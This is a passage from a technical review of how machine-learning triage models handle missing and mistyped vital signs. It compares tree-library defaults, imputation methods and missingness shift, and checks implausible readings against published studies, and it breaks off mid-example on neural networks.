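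The Bordeaux trauma records, in which a blank for oxygen was a bad sign, can illustrate how this works. Imagine a tree with a single question, whether the patient needed oxygen. The records contain 50 patients with a "yes", 507 with a "no" and 121 with a blank, and the tree has to send the blanks down one of its two branches:

| Where the blanks go | Severely injured in the "yes" branch | Severely injured in the "no" branch |
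|---|---|---|
| With "no" | 18.0% (9 of 50) | 22.0% (138 of 628) |
| With "yes" | 33.3% (57 of 171) | 17.8% (90 of 507) |

Sending the blanks with "yes" separates the two groups better, so the tree would learn to do that. A blank would then raise a patient's estimated risk. Combining the blanks with "yes" would also raise the estimate for patients who did need oxygen to 33.3%, although only 18.0% of them were severely injured. A full model can use further splits to separate these patients from those with blanks.

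A tree trained on records from Albacete would probably learn the opposite, and a missing blood pressure would then lower the risk estimate. A learned branch moves the score towards the risk usually associated with a missing value in the training data, so after a missingness shift it can move the score in the wrong direction.

If the training data had no gaps, as in the Luzhou study, the model cannot learn how to handle missing values. The boosted trees in H2O and scikit-learn, a popular Python library, then send a missing value down whichever branch held the most training patients. Most emergency patients are not critically ill, so this will often have the same effect as assuming a normal value. A model trained on complete records with either library could score a live record with gaps, even though nobody had tested it on one.

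CatBoost, another tree library, instead treats a missing number as lower than every recorded one by default, according to its *Missing values processing*. A missing respiratory rate then follows the branch for slow breathing, which could hide that the man with the fever is breathing fast. A missing oxygen saturation follows the branch for low oxygen, which could make a healthy person look critically ill. When CatBoost builds each tree, it always evaluates a split that would separate missing values from all recorded ones, but it may not use that split.

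### The same record in two data formats

A recorded value can also become a missing one before it reaches the model. If developers turn the chief complaint into hundreds of yes-or-no columns, almost every entry in a patient's row is 0. To save space, software can store only the entries that are not 0 (a sparse format) instead of all of them (a dense format). XGBoost's trees treat the omitted zeros as missing, though they treat a 0 in a dense table as a real value.

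Suppose the Bordeaux data had used 0 for "did not need oxygen". In a dense table, a patient who did not need oxygen would follow the "no" branch of the one-question tree and get a risk of 17.8%. In a sparse table, the same patient would have no entry for oxygen, follow the branch for blanks and get 33.3%.

This follows from XGBoost's design. The paper that introduced the method, as quoted in the XGBoost forum thread *How does XGBoost handle missing data?*, lists missing values, frequent zeros and the coding of categories as three causes of sparse data, and proposes one default branch to deal with them. LightGBM, a similar library, does the opposite. According to its *Advanced Topics*, an entry left out of a sparse table counts as zero by default, and only NaN, a marker meaning "not a number", counts as missing. Users can change a setting so that zeros count as missing too, but then a patient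 recorded as needing no oxygen is treated the same as one whom nobody assessed.

Developers may not know which format they are using. Uber's *Productionizing Distributed XGBoost to Train Deep Tree Models with Large Data Sets* describes this problem in Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. Spark uses whichever format takes less space, so a model can train on one format and receive the other in live use. The predictions then become inconsistent, and XGBoost gives no warning. According to XGBoost's Spark tutorial, the software guards against this by putting the zeros back and requiring users to state which value stands for a gap.

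### Placeholder codes

Some databases mark a missing value with an impossible number, such as −9 or 999. Unless someone declares that the code means "missing", the model treats it as a measurement. By default, XGBoost treats only NaN as missing, and its tutorial shows how to declare a code such as −999. CatBoost recognises more than 20 text markers for missing values, including "N/A", "NULL" and a single dash, but its list doesn't include codes such as −9 or 999.

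The direction of the error depends on both the code and the vital sign. A respiratory rate of 999 is above every threshold in a decision tree, so the tree groups the patient with those who breathe fastest. Saturation looks excellent if it is coded as 999 but catastrophic if it is coded as −9. In the illustrative weighted model, a respiratory rate of 999 would add almost 100 to the log-odds, so the model would predict a bad outcome with near certainty whatever the rest of the record contained.

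Codes for missing values, such as 999, can also distort other patients' values. If 2% of respiratory rates are 999 and the rest average 20, the overall average is 39.6. A program that then fills the remaining gaps with the average would record those patients as taking about 40 breaths a minute, which scores 3 points in NEWS2.

An undeclared code may cause no trouble for years. If every gap in the training data contains 999, a decision tree can learn what kind of patient has that value, much as it would learn a branch for blanks. Trouble starts if the hospital changes to a record system that uses −9, because every patient with a gap then moves from the top of the range to the bottom. A range check would catch either code, but if it replaces the code with a blank, the developer still has to choose a value to fill it.

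### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Researchers usually compare fills by their effect on accuracy across all patients. Kophimai and colleagues did this with 331,151 emergency records from a hospital in north-eastern Thailand, covering 2016 to 2021. Pulse and respiratory rate were each missing in 4.4% of records, temperature in 9.7% and oxygen saturation in 10.9%. The researchers tried five ways of handling the gaps with each of five types of model. The models had to sort patients into eight outcomes: death within 1, 3, 7, 28 or 60 days, intensive care, ordinary admission, or none of these. Accuracy on the test data was:

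| Method | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 71.26% | 80.68% | 84.44% | 85.81% | 85.85% |
| Zero, after min–max scaling | 73.35% | 82.21% | 85.43% | 86.57% | 86.59% |
| Average | 73.39% | 81.93% | 85.38% | 86.59% | 86.47% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.25% | 82.05% | 85.43% | 86.39% | 86.32% |
| MissForest | 73.39% | 81.94% | 85.38% | 86.24% | 86.47% |

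The researchers conclude that XGBoost with gaps filled by zeros performed best, and that tree models were less sensitive than logistic regression to the choice of method. But results for any one model differ by at most 0.35 percentage points across the four fills. The row for dropped records is not a fair comparison, because the researchers removed those records before setting aside the test data, so these models were tested on different patients. The average and MissForest also give identical results for three of the five models, which is hard to explain if they filled the gaps with different values.

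Accuracy is a poor guide here because most patients had the same outcome. "None of these" applied to 275,958 records, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 83.3% of the time. Only 383 patients, or 0.12%, died within a day, so a model could miss all of them and lose at most 0.12 percentage points of accuracy. That is also the difference in accuracy between filling gaps with zeros and filling them with averages in XGBoost.

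The results for deaths within a day vary with the fill. With LightGBM, zeros and averages give almost the same accuracy (86.57% and 86.59%), but the AUROC for death within a day is 0.957 with zeros and 0.994 with averages. With XGBoost, zeros do slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.995 against 0.988 for averages. Some of this variation may be chance, because the test data would have held only about 77 such deaths, but it would not have been visible from the accuracy figures.

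The study also doesn't report results separately for incomplete records, although those are the records that the fills change. In a complete record there is nothing to fill, so the choice of method can matter only through what the model learned in training. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on complete records + q × accuracy on incomplete records

where q is the share of records that are incomplete. Suppose 2% of records have a gap and the model is right 90% of the time on both groups. If a bad fill cuts accuracy on the incomplete records to 60%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.4%. If the researchers tested the model on complete records alone, q is zero and the fall does not show up at all.

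Reporting accuracy separately for incomplete records would help, but that figure is also an average and could still hide errors. In Albacete, a model that took a missing blood pressure to mean "not level I" would be right for more than 99.8% of the visits where blood pressure was missing, but it would miss nearly three-quarters of all level I patients.

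## Which methods predict well from an incomplete record, and when do they stop working?

A model can predict from an incomplete record using only the recorded values, or it can also use the fact that others are missing. Catoire and colleagues, who collected the Bordeaux trauma records, give the example of a model that estimates the risk of severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood-thinning medication. A patient with such an injury may be unable to answer, so a blank is evidence of severe injury, and either a yes or a no is evidence against it.

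Suppose 600 patients arrive after a blow to the head and 60 of them have a severe brain injury. Of the 100 who cannot report their medication, 30 have the injury, as do 30 of the 500 who can. For a patient who cannot answer, a model that ignores the blank medication field would estimate the overall risk of 10%, while one that uses the blank as evidence would estimate 30%.

In the notation introduced earlier, O stands for the recorded values and R for the missingness pattern. With Y for the outcome, the two possible targets are:

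- the *values-only risk*, P(Y | O)
- the *pattern-aware risk*, P(Y | O, R)

Catoire and colleagues call these the missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional probabilities. They are equal when the pattern of missing values adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded values. Otherwise, they can differ even for complete records. In the example, patients who can report their medication have an average risk of 6%, not 10%.

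The pattern-aware risk is easier to estimate than the values-only risk. Every patient in the training data has a missingness pattern, so a developer can look at what happened to patients with the same pattern and the same recorded values. The values-only risk for someone with a saturation of 92% is an average over everyone whose true saturation is 92%, including people nobody measured. The data do not show which unmeasured patients had a saturation of 92%, so the developer has to make an assumption about them.

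To estimate how strongly an input affects an outcome, statisticians usually need data that are missing at random. Yet several methods that fail by that standard give the best possible predictions even when data are missing not at random. According to Catoire and colleagues, this is because the methods estimate the pattern-aware risk, which does not require data to be missing at random.

### From a blank to a prediction

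Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at the Bordeaux trauma centre after a crash. She is alert and does not need oxygen, but nobody knows whether she has a clotting disorder. The model has to estimate her risk of severe injury from her age, mental status, need for oxygen and clotting.

With pattern submodels, the developer groups the training patients by which inputs staff recorded and fits a separate model to each group. For the woman, the software uses the model trained on the 78 Bordeaux patients who lacked only the clotting item. That model has three inputs, so no missing value has to be filled in. A variant called complete-case submodels trains the same three-input model on every patient with at least those three values, here 502 instead of 78. The variant has more data, but it mixes patients with different patterns and in general estimates neither target correctly.

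Multiple imputation uses the other columns in the training data to draw several plausible values for each missing one, which produces several completed datasets. It fits a model to each dataset and averages the weights. For the new patient, it draws her clotting status repeatedly and averages the resulting risks. Suppose 10% of patients like her have a clotting disorder, and the model gives a risk of 36% with the disorder and 16% without it. Over many draws, her estimate approaches 0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 16% = 18%. A related method, marginalisation, calculates this average directly from the probabilities.

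Multiple imputation with missingness indicators adds a yes-or-no input for each measurement, showing whether staff recorded it. The software still draws values for a patient's missing clotting status, but the model also uses the fact that it is missing to estimate the risk of severe injury. If a missing clotting status raises the odds of severe injury by a fifth, an estimate of 18% rises to about 21%.

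Deterministic imputation replaces a missing value with a single number, such as zero, the average or a prediction from the other inputs. How well this works depends on the model that uses the filled-in data. If missing breathing rates are filled in as 20.37 breaths a minute, a flexible model, such as a large set of decision trees, can learn that patients with exactly that value were never measured, because no nurse would record it, and can estimate their risk separately. It could not do this with a fill of 16, because many patients do breathe 16 times a minute. A linear model cannot single out one value in the middle of the range. Catoire and colleagues left constant fills out of their simulation for a similar reason.

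Treating missingness as an attribute is a version of the learned branches described earlier. "Not recorded" becomes a possible value of an input, so a tree can also give blanks their own branch. The woman's record follows whichever branch the tree learned for a missing clotting entry.

The methods differ in what they estimate and in what has to be true for the estimate to be right:

| Method | Target | Main requirement |
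|---|---|---|
| Pattern submodels | Pattern-aware risk | Enough training patients with each pattern |
| Multiple imputation | Values-only risk | Among patients with the same outcome and recorded values, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | Pattern-aware risk | The model lets each blank change the risk in the right way |
| Deterministic imputation | Pattern-aware risk | The model is flexible enough to separate filled values from real ones |
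| Missingness as an attribute | Pattern-aware risk | The trees are flexible enough, with enough blanks to learn from |

Multiple imputation requires slightly less than missing at random, because whether a value is missing may depend on the outcome. The head-injury example meets this requirement if a patient's ability to answer depends on the injury and not on whether they take the drug. Multiple imputation also needs models of the right form for both the outcome and the missing values. The other methods work whatever the reasons for the gaps, as long as the same reasons apply when the model is in use.

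### Five simulated reasons for a gap

Catoire and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data with two inputs, one of which could be missing. Their five scenarios differed only in what caused the gaps. In each, they raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, generating 1,000 training records and 1,000 test records at each step. They compared each method's average squared error with the lowest error possible for each target.

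| What the gaps depend on | Are the two targets equal? | Submodels, and multiple imputation with indicators | Multiple imputation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| 2. Recorded values only | Yes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| 3. The missing value | Only in complete records | Close to the best pattern-aware result | Close to neither target |
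| 4. The missing value and the outcome | No | Close to the best pattern-aware result | Close to neither target |
| 5. The outcome, but not the missing value | No | Close to the best pattern-aware result | Close to the best values-only result |

Whenever the two targets differed, the best pattern-aware prediction had lower error than the best values-only prediction, as expected, because it uses more information. Complete-case submodels did well in scenarios 1 and 2 and came close to the best values-only prediction in scenario 3, but matched neither target overall in scenarios 4 and 5.

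The simulation was an easy test for the pattern-aware methods. Only one input could be missing, so there were just two patterns, and each submodel had plenty of data unless gaps were very rare. The gaps also had the same cause in training and testing, which is not always true in a hospital.

### What happened with real trauma patients

The Bordeaux data were harder to work with because three of the four inputs could be missing, and all eight combinations of missing and recorded values occurred. Catoire and colleagues predicted each of the 678 patients' probability of severe injury with a model trained on the other 677. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a severe injury and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A prediction of 20% scores 0.04 if the patient has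 no severe injury and 0.64 if the patient has one.

| Missing inputs | Patients | Pattern submodels | Multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Oxygen | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clotting | 78 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.345 |
| Mental status | 45 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.340 |
| Oxygen and clotting | 15 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
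| Mental status and oxygen | 11 | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.227 |
| Mental status and clotting | 10 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.469 |
| All three | 2 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.291 |
| **All patients** | **678** | **0.165** | **0.228** | **0.299** |

Pattern submodels had the best overall score, but multiple imputation did better on every missing-data pattern with 45 or fewer patients. A submodel learns only from patients with exactly its own pattern. To predict for one of the two patients who lacked all three values, the submodel could learn only from the other, while multiple imputation used all 677.

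The submodels' advantage came almost entirely from complete records. Among the 254 patients with at least one missing value, the average scores were nearly the same, at 0.225 for submodels and 0.227 for multiple imputation, so this result is only weak evidence about which method is better for a patient with missing data.

The indicators did worst, although they had matched the submodels in the simulation. Catoire and colleagues attribute this to the lack of interaction terms in their model. Without them, an indicator adds the same amount to the log-odds for every patient missing that input, whereas a submodel can also change the weights of the other inputs. For example, if age matters more in patients whose mental status is unknown, a submodel can give age more weight for those patients.

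That explanation seems incomplete. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would have scored about 0.170, so both versions of multiple imputation did worse than a forecast that ignores the patient's data. A logistic regression without interactions can produce that forecast by setting all its weights to zero, so leaving out an interaction should not raise its score far above 0.170. Both versions also did badly on complete records, where the new patient has no missing values. The poor scores seem more likely to come from a problem in how the analysis fitted or combined the models than from a weakness of imputation.

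Even the submodels improved only slightly on the average-risk forecast. The 95% confidence interval for their score, 0.147 to 0.183, includes 0.170. The Bordeaux results therefore don't settle which method a triage model should use.

### The number of patients each method needs

Each input that can be missing doubles the number of possible patterns. The seven measurements in NEWS2 allow 128 patterns, and a model with ten such inputs would need up to 1,024 submodels. Most patients would share a few common patterns, but those with rare patterns may include the patients for whom an error matters most, such as someone in shock with only a pulse and level of consciousness on record.

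Methods that fill in missing values need more training data. In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) simulated models with ten inputs and an outcome that affected 20% of patients. They began with datasets that met the usual minimum size for developing a clinical model, then removed values from 10% to 60% of records. The resulting models often overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. In some scenarios, the models needed twice the minimum number of patients to match models trained on complete data. The researchers found no single multiplier that worked in every scenario, so they recommend simulating the expected gaps before collecting data.

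### Using the same method in training, testing and live use

Multiple imputation is difficult to use at triage because a new patient's outcome is not yet known. When statisticians use it to train a model, they use the outcome to help predict each missing value, because leaving it out biases the weights. The hospital therefore needs an imputation model that works without the outcome, supplied with the prediction model. Another option is to add each new patient to a large stored dataset and impute everything again, which requires access to the data and enough computing power for every arrival.

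Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, studied which methods work well together when a model is trained, tested and used live. Using simulated data and lung surgery records, they compared dropping incomplete records, filling in averages, filling in a single predicted value, multiple imputation and pattern submodels. They wanted a training method that made the live model as accurate as possible and a testing method that estimated that accuracy correctly.

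Their advice depends on whether the live system accepts gaps. If staff must enter every value before the software gives a result, developers should use multiple imputation for any gaps in the training and test data. If the live system accepts gaps, developers should use the same imputation method in training and testing. Common combinations of methods broke these rules and gave biased estimates of accuracy. Martin and colleagues add that testers should reuse the imputation model from training, because fitting a new one to the test data also biases these estimates.

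A developer who tests with multiple imputation and then ships software that fills gaps with averages has not tested the product the hospital will use. Using the same method in testing and in the shipped software solves that problem, but it can't help if the causes of the gaps change.

### When a blank changes its meaning

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2023) points out that rates of missing data often depend on record-keeping policies. The rates can therefore change between hospitals and over time even when the patients do not. Missingness shift can also begin during model development. If a research team measures inputs that nurses won't routinely have, the training data will contain fewer gaps than live records, and the gaps will have different causes.

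In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients become critically ill. Nurses don't measure oxygen saturation in 400 patients who look well. All 400 have normal saturation, and 4 of them become critically ill. Of the 600 patients the nurses do measure, 120 have low saturation, and 60 of those become critically ill. The other 480 have normal saturation, and 36 of those become critically ill.

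A pattern-aware model trained on these records learns a risk of 1% for a blank. The hospital then starts measuring everyone, but a faulty sensor loses a fifth of the readings at random. The patients are the same kind of people as before, yet the learned risks are now wrong for most of them:

| Saturation on record | Learned risk | True risk after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% |
| Normal | 7.5% | 4.5% |
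| Blank | 1% | 10% |

Of the next 1,000 patients, 200 have no saturation reading. The model predicts that 2 of these 200 will become critically ill, but the true number is 20. About 12 of those 20 have low saturation, and a working sensor would have raised their estimated risk to 50%. The model also overestimates the risk of patients with a normal reading, because that group now includes the healthy people whose saturation nurses used to leave unmeasured.

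A model that estimated the values-only risk would give 10% for a blank and 4.5% for a normal reading, both before and after the change. Before the change, it would have overestimated the risk for the 400 healthy patients. Using the blank as evidence improves the Brier score from 0.071 to 0.067 in the original hospital, but worsens it from 0.073 to 0.075 once the sensor fails. These differences are small, even though the model failed to predict 18 critically ill patients.

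A developer could not work out the values-only model's 4.5% from the original records, because nobody had measured the saturation of the 400 healthy patients. The figure relies on all of them having a normal saturation, which in practice the developer would have to assume.

Missingness indicators help with some kinds of shift. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou et al.) shows that when indicators are available, the problem reduces to covariate shift, in which the mix of records changes but the risk attached to each kind of record stays the same. It also proves that without indicators, for example when a database stores unreported conditions as zeros, the best linear model from the old setting can perform arbitrarily badly in the new one. The sensor failure is a harder problem than covariate shift because the risk attached to a blank rises from 1% to 10%, and an indicator records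 only that the value is missing, not why.

According to *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, each missingness pattern has a best predictor that stays the same when the patterns become more or less common. The StableMiss method approximates all these predictors with one model and makes that model rely less on links between the inputs and the pattern. It outperformed competing methods on synthetic and real data. But it has a similar limit, because if the best prediction for a blank changes, as in the invented hospital, no model can learn the new prediction from the old records.

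A method can be less reliable for patients with few missing values than for patients overall. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied a method that gives a set of possible outcomes, which should include the true one 90% of the time. The method met that target overall on the GOSSIS dataset, but for a group of patients with few missing values, the set included the true outcome only 82% of the time.

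### A weekend test of changing habits

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader change. It uses "clinical presence" for the whole process by which staff decide what to measure and when. In a clinical presence shift, this process changes but the patients, and the risk that goes with a given condition, stay the same.

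The team tested this with intensive care patients at the Boston hospital, using an older version of the MIMIC database. Their models predicted survival from 21 laboratory tests taken during the first 24 hours. Staff ordered fewer tests at weekends for patients who went on to do well, so the researchers used weekends as a natural experiment. They trained one version of each model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, with equal numbers of patients, and tested both on the same group of weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference in how well the two versions ranked patients.

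| Model | Uses the pattern or timing of tests? | Transfer loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint, the team's own model | Yes, and also predicts the next tests | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Indicators and time since the last test | Yes | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Last results only | No | 0.015 (0.009) |
| Hourly averages | No | 0.015 (0.011) |
| Sequence of results only | No | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Last results and number of tests | Yes | 0.017 (0.010) |
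| GRU-D, which fades old information over time | Yes | 0.020 (0.012) |

Jeanselme and colleagues found that models that ignored missingness were less accurate and did not transfer more reliably. They conclude that the many developers who leave it out, hoping the model will transfer better, are making a mistake. They recommend DeepJoint, which jointly predicts survival, which tests staff will order next, and when they will order them.

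The results don't show that using missingness protects a model against transfer loss, and they give no sign that ignoring it does. Of the four models that used the missingness pattern, two had the lowest transfer losses and two had the highest. The differences between models are also smaller than the standard deviations. And because transfer loss is an absolute difference, random variation makes it positive even for a model that transfers perfectly.

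The test was also mild, because the same hospital treated the patients on all seven days. It included nothing like a failed sensor or a hospital that starts measuring every patient. The mathematical argument for DeepJoint applies only to very small changes. The team chose laboratory tests because doctors must decide to order them, and warned that vital signs, which machines often collect, may follow a different pattern.

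### Testing with the wrong pattern of gaps

A mismatch in the pattern of missing values can mislead developers choosing between models, even when the models have learned nothing from the gaps. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on complete data from 64 public datasets of measurements over time, none of them chosen for a link to triage. They then deleted 5% to 30% of the values from the validation and test data, either at scattered points or in one continuous block. In patient monitoring, a loose wire might cause scattered gaps, and a sensor that has come off might cause a continuous one.

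The researchers chose the model that did best on the validation data and recorded its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy within each class, on the test data. Choosing a model on validation data with a different type of gap from the test data lowered balanced accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average. The reduction was negligible with 5% of values missing but reached 2.46 points with 30% missing. Most of it came from cases where the validation data had continuous gaps and the test data had scattered ones. The opposite mismatch lowered balanced accuracy by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance.

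The type of gap changed which model was chosen in 35.5% of comparisons. When it did, accuracy fell in 58.3% of cases and rose in 37.3%. Small validation sets caused bigger errors than a mismatch in gap type between the two sets. Even when both sets had scattered gaps, the chosen model fell 2.06 points short of the best of the three models.

Zhao and colleagues deleted values at random, regardless of what they were, and filled the gaps in the same simple way for every model. The study therefore tests the effect of the pattern of gaps separately from the reasons for them. In triage, the reasons are likely to matter more, because a record usually contains only one reading of each vital sign. Deleting readings at random would test how a triage model handles a failed sensor, but not how it handles a patient whose blood pressure staff could not measure.

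### Should a model use missingness as evidence?

Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* that, in many real problems, the models that predict best are those that treat a missing value as information. A model that ignores a blank could also rate a collapsed patient as average. Developers can estimate risk from the recorded values and the pattern of blanks directly from their records, but estimating it from the values alone requires an assumption about unmeasured patients that the records cannot confirm.

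Catoire and colleagues note a drawback of using the pattern of missing values: missingness shift can cancel the benefit, while a correct prediction from the values alone would be unaffected. The model can itself cause this shift, because nurses who come to rely on its score may measure different patients than before. Where a missing value lowers the estimated risk, as it would for blood pressure in Albacete, skipping the measurement makes the patient look safer, which is a poor incentive in triage.

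There is no strong evidence from triage for either using or ignoring the pattern of missing data. Catoire and colleagues did not test the effect of missingness shift, and the weekend experiment involved small changes in laboratory tests. The choice therefore depends on how stable the reasons for the gaps are in a particular department. Ignoring the pattern is not a safe default, because a model that uses only the recorded values can also be wrong if staff skip measurements for reasons not in the record.

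Recording why a value is missing would weaken the objection to using its absence as a predictor. The Korean hospital's "uncheckable" entry already does this to some extent. In the invented hospital, a note that the sensor had failed would let the software assign a 10% risk to those patients and keep the 1% risk for patients whom nurses had chosen not to measure. Without such a note, even a perfectly fitted model can't distinguish the two groups and has to give them the same risk.

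## How can a system tell a wrong number from a very sick patient?

A recorded number can be as ambiguous as a blank. The pulse of 18 in the Sheffield sample could be correct, in which case it scores 3 points in NEWS2, or it could be a pulse of 81 with its digits swapped, which scores 0. A rule that uses only this number will treat both cases alike and be wrong about one of them. The system needs more information, such as the patient's other readings, an earlier reading or a second measurement.

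### Where wrong numbers come from

Some wrong numbers come from typing errors. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff at four Oxford hospitals measured pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation with a machine, then typed the results into a tablet computer on the same stand. Nothing checked that the typed numbers matched the measured ones. A dropped digit can turn a systolic pressure of 108 into 18, a lost decimal point can turn 38.4 °C into 384, and a slip between fields can put the pulse in the box for respiratory rate. Staff can also enter a correct number in the wrong unit, as with the Celsius temperatures in MIMIC's Fahrenheit column.

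Some wrong numbers look ordinary. Among 4.4 million sets of readings from Oxford inpatients, 15.0% of temperatures were exactly 36.0 °C. Jackson and colleagues estimate that 11.3% of all temperatures were recorded as 36.0 instead of the true value, probably because nobody had taken the patient's temperature. The estimate assumes that true temperatures follow a smooth curve, though two curves gave similar results. A false 36.0 scores 1 point in NEWS2, which is too high for a patient with a normal temperature and too low for one at 39.5 °C, who should get 2. Pedersen and colleagues found an implausible value in only 0.2% of their Danish records, so range checks may miss most wrong numbers.

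Sensors produce errors when they slip or the patient moves. *Remote Home Monitoring of Continuous Vital Sign Measurements by Wearables* followed 20 patients at home after bowel surgery and found that a median of 15.6% of heart-rate data and 21.8% of respiratory-rate data was artefact. Hospital monitoring is better controlled, but *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* found that the health record agreed with the bedside monitoring system for only five of eight vital signs. Most differences were small or moderate, and a few were large. Neither study took place at a triage desk, where a nurse usually takes one reading and can see whether the sensor is on properly.

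Pulse oximeters can be wrong even when the sensor is in place. They estimate oxygen saturation from the light that passes through a finger, so cold hands and nail varnish can distort the reading. They also tend to read too high in people with dark skin, and most cannot distinguish oxygen from carbon monoxide in the blood. A patient whose true saturation is 88% may have a reading of 94%. A range check would accept that reading, and a second one from the same device may repeat the error.

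### Checking a suspicious reading

Medical laboratories face a similar problem before they release a result. *Estimación de los límites de cambio (deltacheck) en el laboratorio clínico*, a Spanish paper, describes three checks they use: limits on the result itself, limits on its change from the patient's previous result, and limits predicted from a related measurement. Triage software could apply the same checks to vital signs, with the advantage that the patient is still there for staff to measure again.

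The simplest check, and the first to apply, is against hard physical limits. An oxygen saturation of 104% and a negative pulse are both impossible by definition. For most measurements, though, nobody knows the exact limits of what is possible. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* points out that many clinical observations have no agreed standard for setting a cut-off, and that hospitals may need different limits.

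Published limits differ widely. *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) sets very permissive limits for intensive care data. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses much stricter ones for emergency patients. The last column gives the low readings that score the maximum 3 points in NEWS2.

| Measurement | Subedar and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Low readings scoring 3 points |
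|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 1–600 | 40–200 | 40 or less |
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 1–70 | 10–50 | 8 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1–400 | 60–250 | 90 or less |
| Temperature (°C) | 21–50 | 34.5–43.0 | 35.0 or less |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 1–100 | 60–100 | 91 or less |

(Liu and colleagues print the upper temperature limit as "< 43.0 °C", presumably a slip for "> 43.0 °C".)

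Three other papers set heart-rate limits between these two sets. *Identification and Prediction of Clinical Phenotypes in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* accepted 30 to 250, and *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* 20 to 250. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (Arora, Mortagy and colleagues, 2023) used 30 to 200, stating that a living patient's heart rate cannot be below 30. Of the five sets, only Subedar and colleagues' would accept the Sheffield pulse of 18.

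A narrower set of limits can trigger a warning instead of a rejection. These limits should depend on age, since a pulse of 160 is common in a crying baby but alarming in a resting 15-year-old. *Benchmarking emergency department triage prediction models with machine learning* (2021) uses two sets of limits. It blanks values outside the wide limits and moves any others outside the narrow limits to the nearest valid number. A live system could instead ask the nurse to confirm any value between the narrow and wide limits.

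Comparing related readings can catch errors that a range check would miss. Arora and colleagues require the mean blood pressure, which most monitors report separately, to be within 5% of two-thirds of the diastolic (lower) pressure plus one-third of the systolic pressure. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 128/76, a mean pressure of 93 and a pulse of 88, and the nurse swaps the pulse and the diastolic pressure. A pulse of 76 and a pressure of 128/88 both look normal. But the formula now gives a mean of about 101, and the recorded 93 is more than 5% below that, so the record fails the check. This works only if the triage record includes the mean pressure.

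To check a reading against earlier ones, a system needs a limit on how fast the vital sign can change. Arora and colleagues allow temperature to change by at most 2 °C in an hour. If an ambulance crew recorded 36.2 °C and the triage nurse records 39.4 °C half an hour later, at least one reading is probably wrong, but the rule cannot show which. Such a limit is risky for heart rate because a sudden abnormal rhythm can double the pulse within seconds. A reading that matches an earlier one may also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that temperatures of exactly 36.0 °C were more common after a normal set of vital signs, perhaps because staff expected no change and did not measure again.

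The most direct check is to measure again, preferably with a different method. A nurse can count the pulse at the wrist to check a monitor's reading, or move an oximeter to a warmer finger. A normal second reading does not always mean the abnormal one was false. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* notes that even brief abnormalities can help predict how a patient will do. Both readings should therefore stay in the record.

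### What models do with an impossible number

If a wrong number gets through these checks, its effect depends on the type of model. Suppose a logistic model adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a bad outcome for each degree Celsius, and someone enters a patient's normal temperature of 98.6 °F as 98.6 °C. The error adds 0.3 × (98.6 − 37.0), or about 18.5, to the log-odds. That multiplies the odds by roughly 100 million, so a risk of 2% becomes more than 99.9999%.

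The opposite mistake, such as the earlier example of 38.4 °C in a Fahrenheit column, is more dangerous. The same model then gives odds about 35,000 times lower than it would for the correct temperature, a difference that can outweigh everything else in the record.

A decision tree limits how far an impossible number can distort the risk score, but the error is harder to notice because the score looks ordinary. The tree groups the number with the nearest real extremes, as it does with the placeholder code 999, so a reading of 98.6 °C gets the risk of a high fever and one of about 4 °C gets the risk of the coldest patients in the training data. It treats real extremes the same way. If the training data contain nobody below 34.5 °C, a patient at 29.1 °C gets the same score as one at 34.5 °C with otherwise identical readings.

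Neural networks are harder to predict. Many consist of units that output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the last threshold, the network behaves like a linear model, with a slope that few or no training patients helped to set. A tiny invented network for temperature T shows the problem:

log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × max(0, T − 38) − w × max(0, T − 40)

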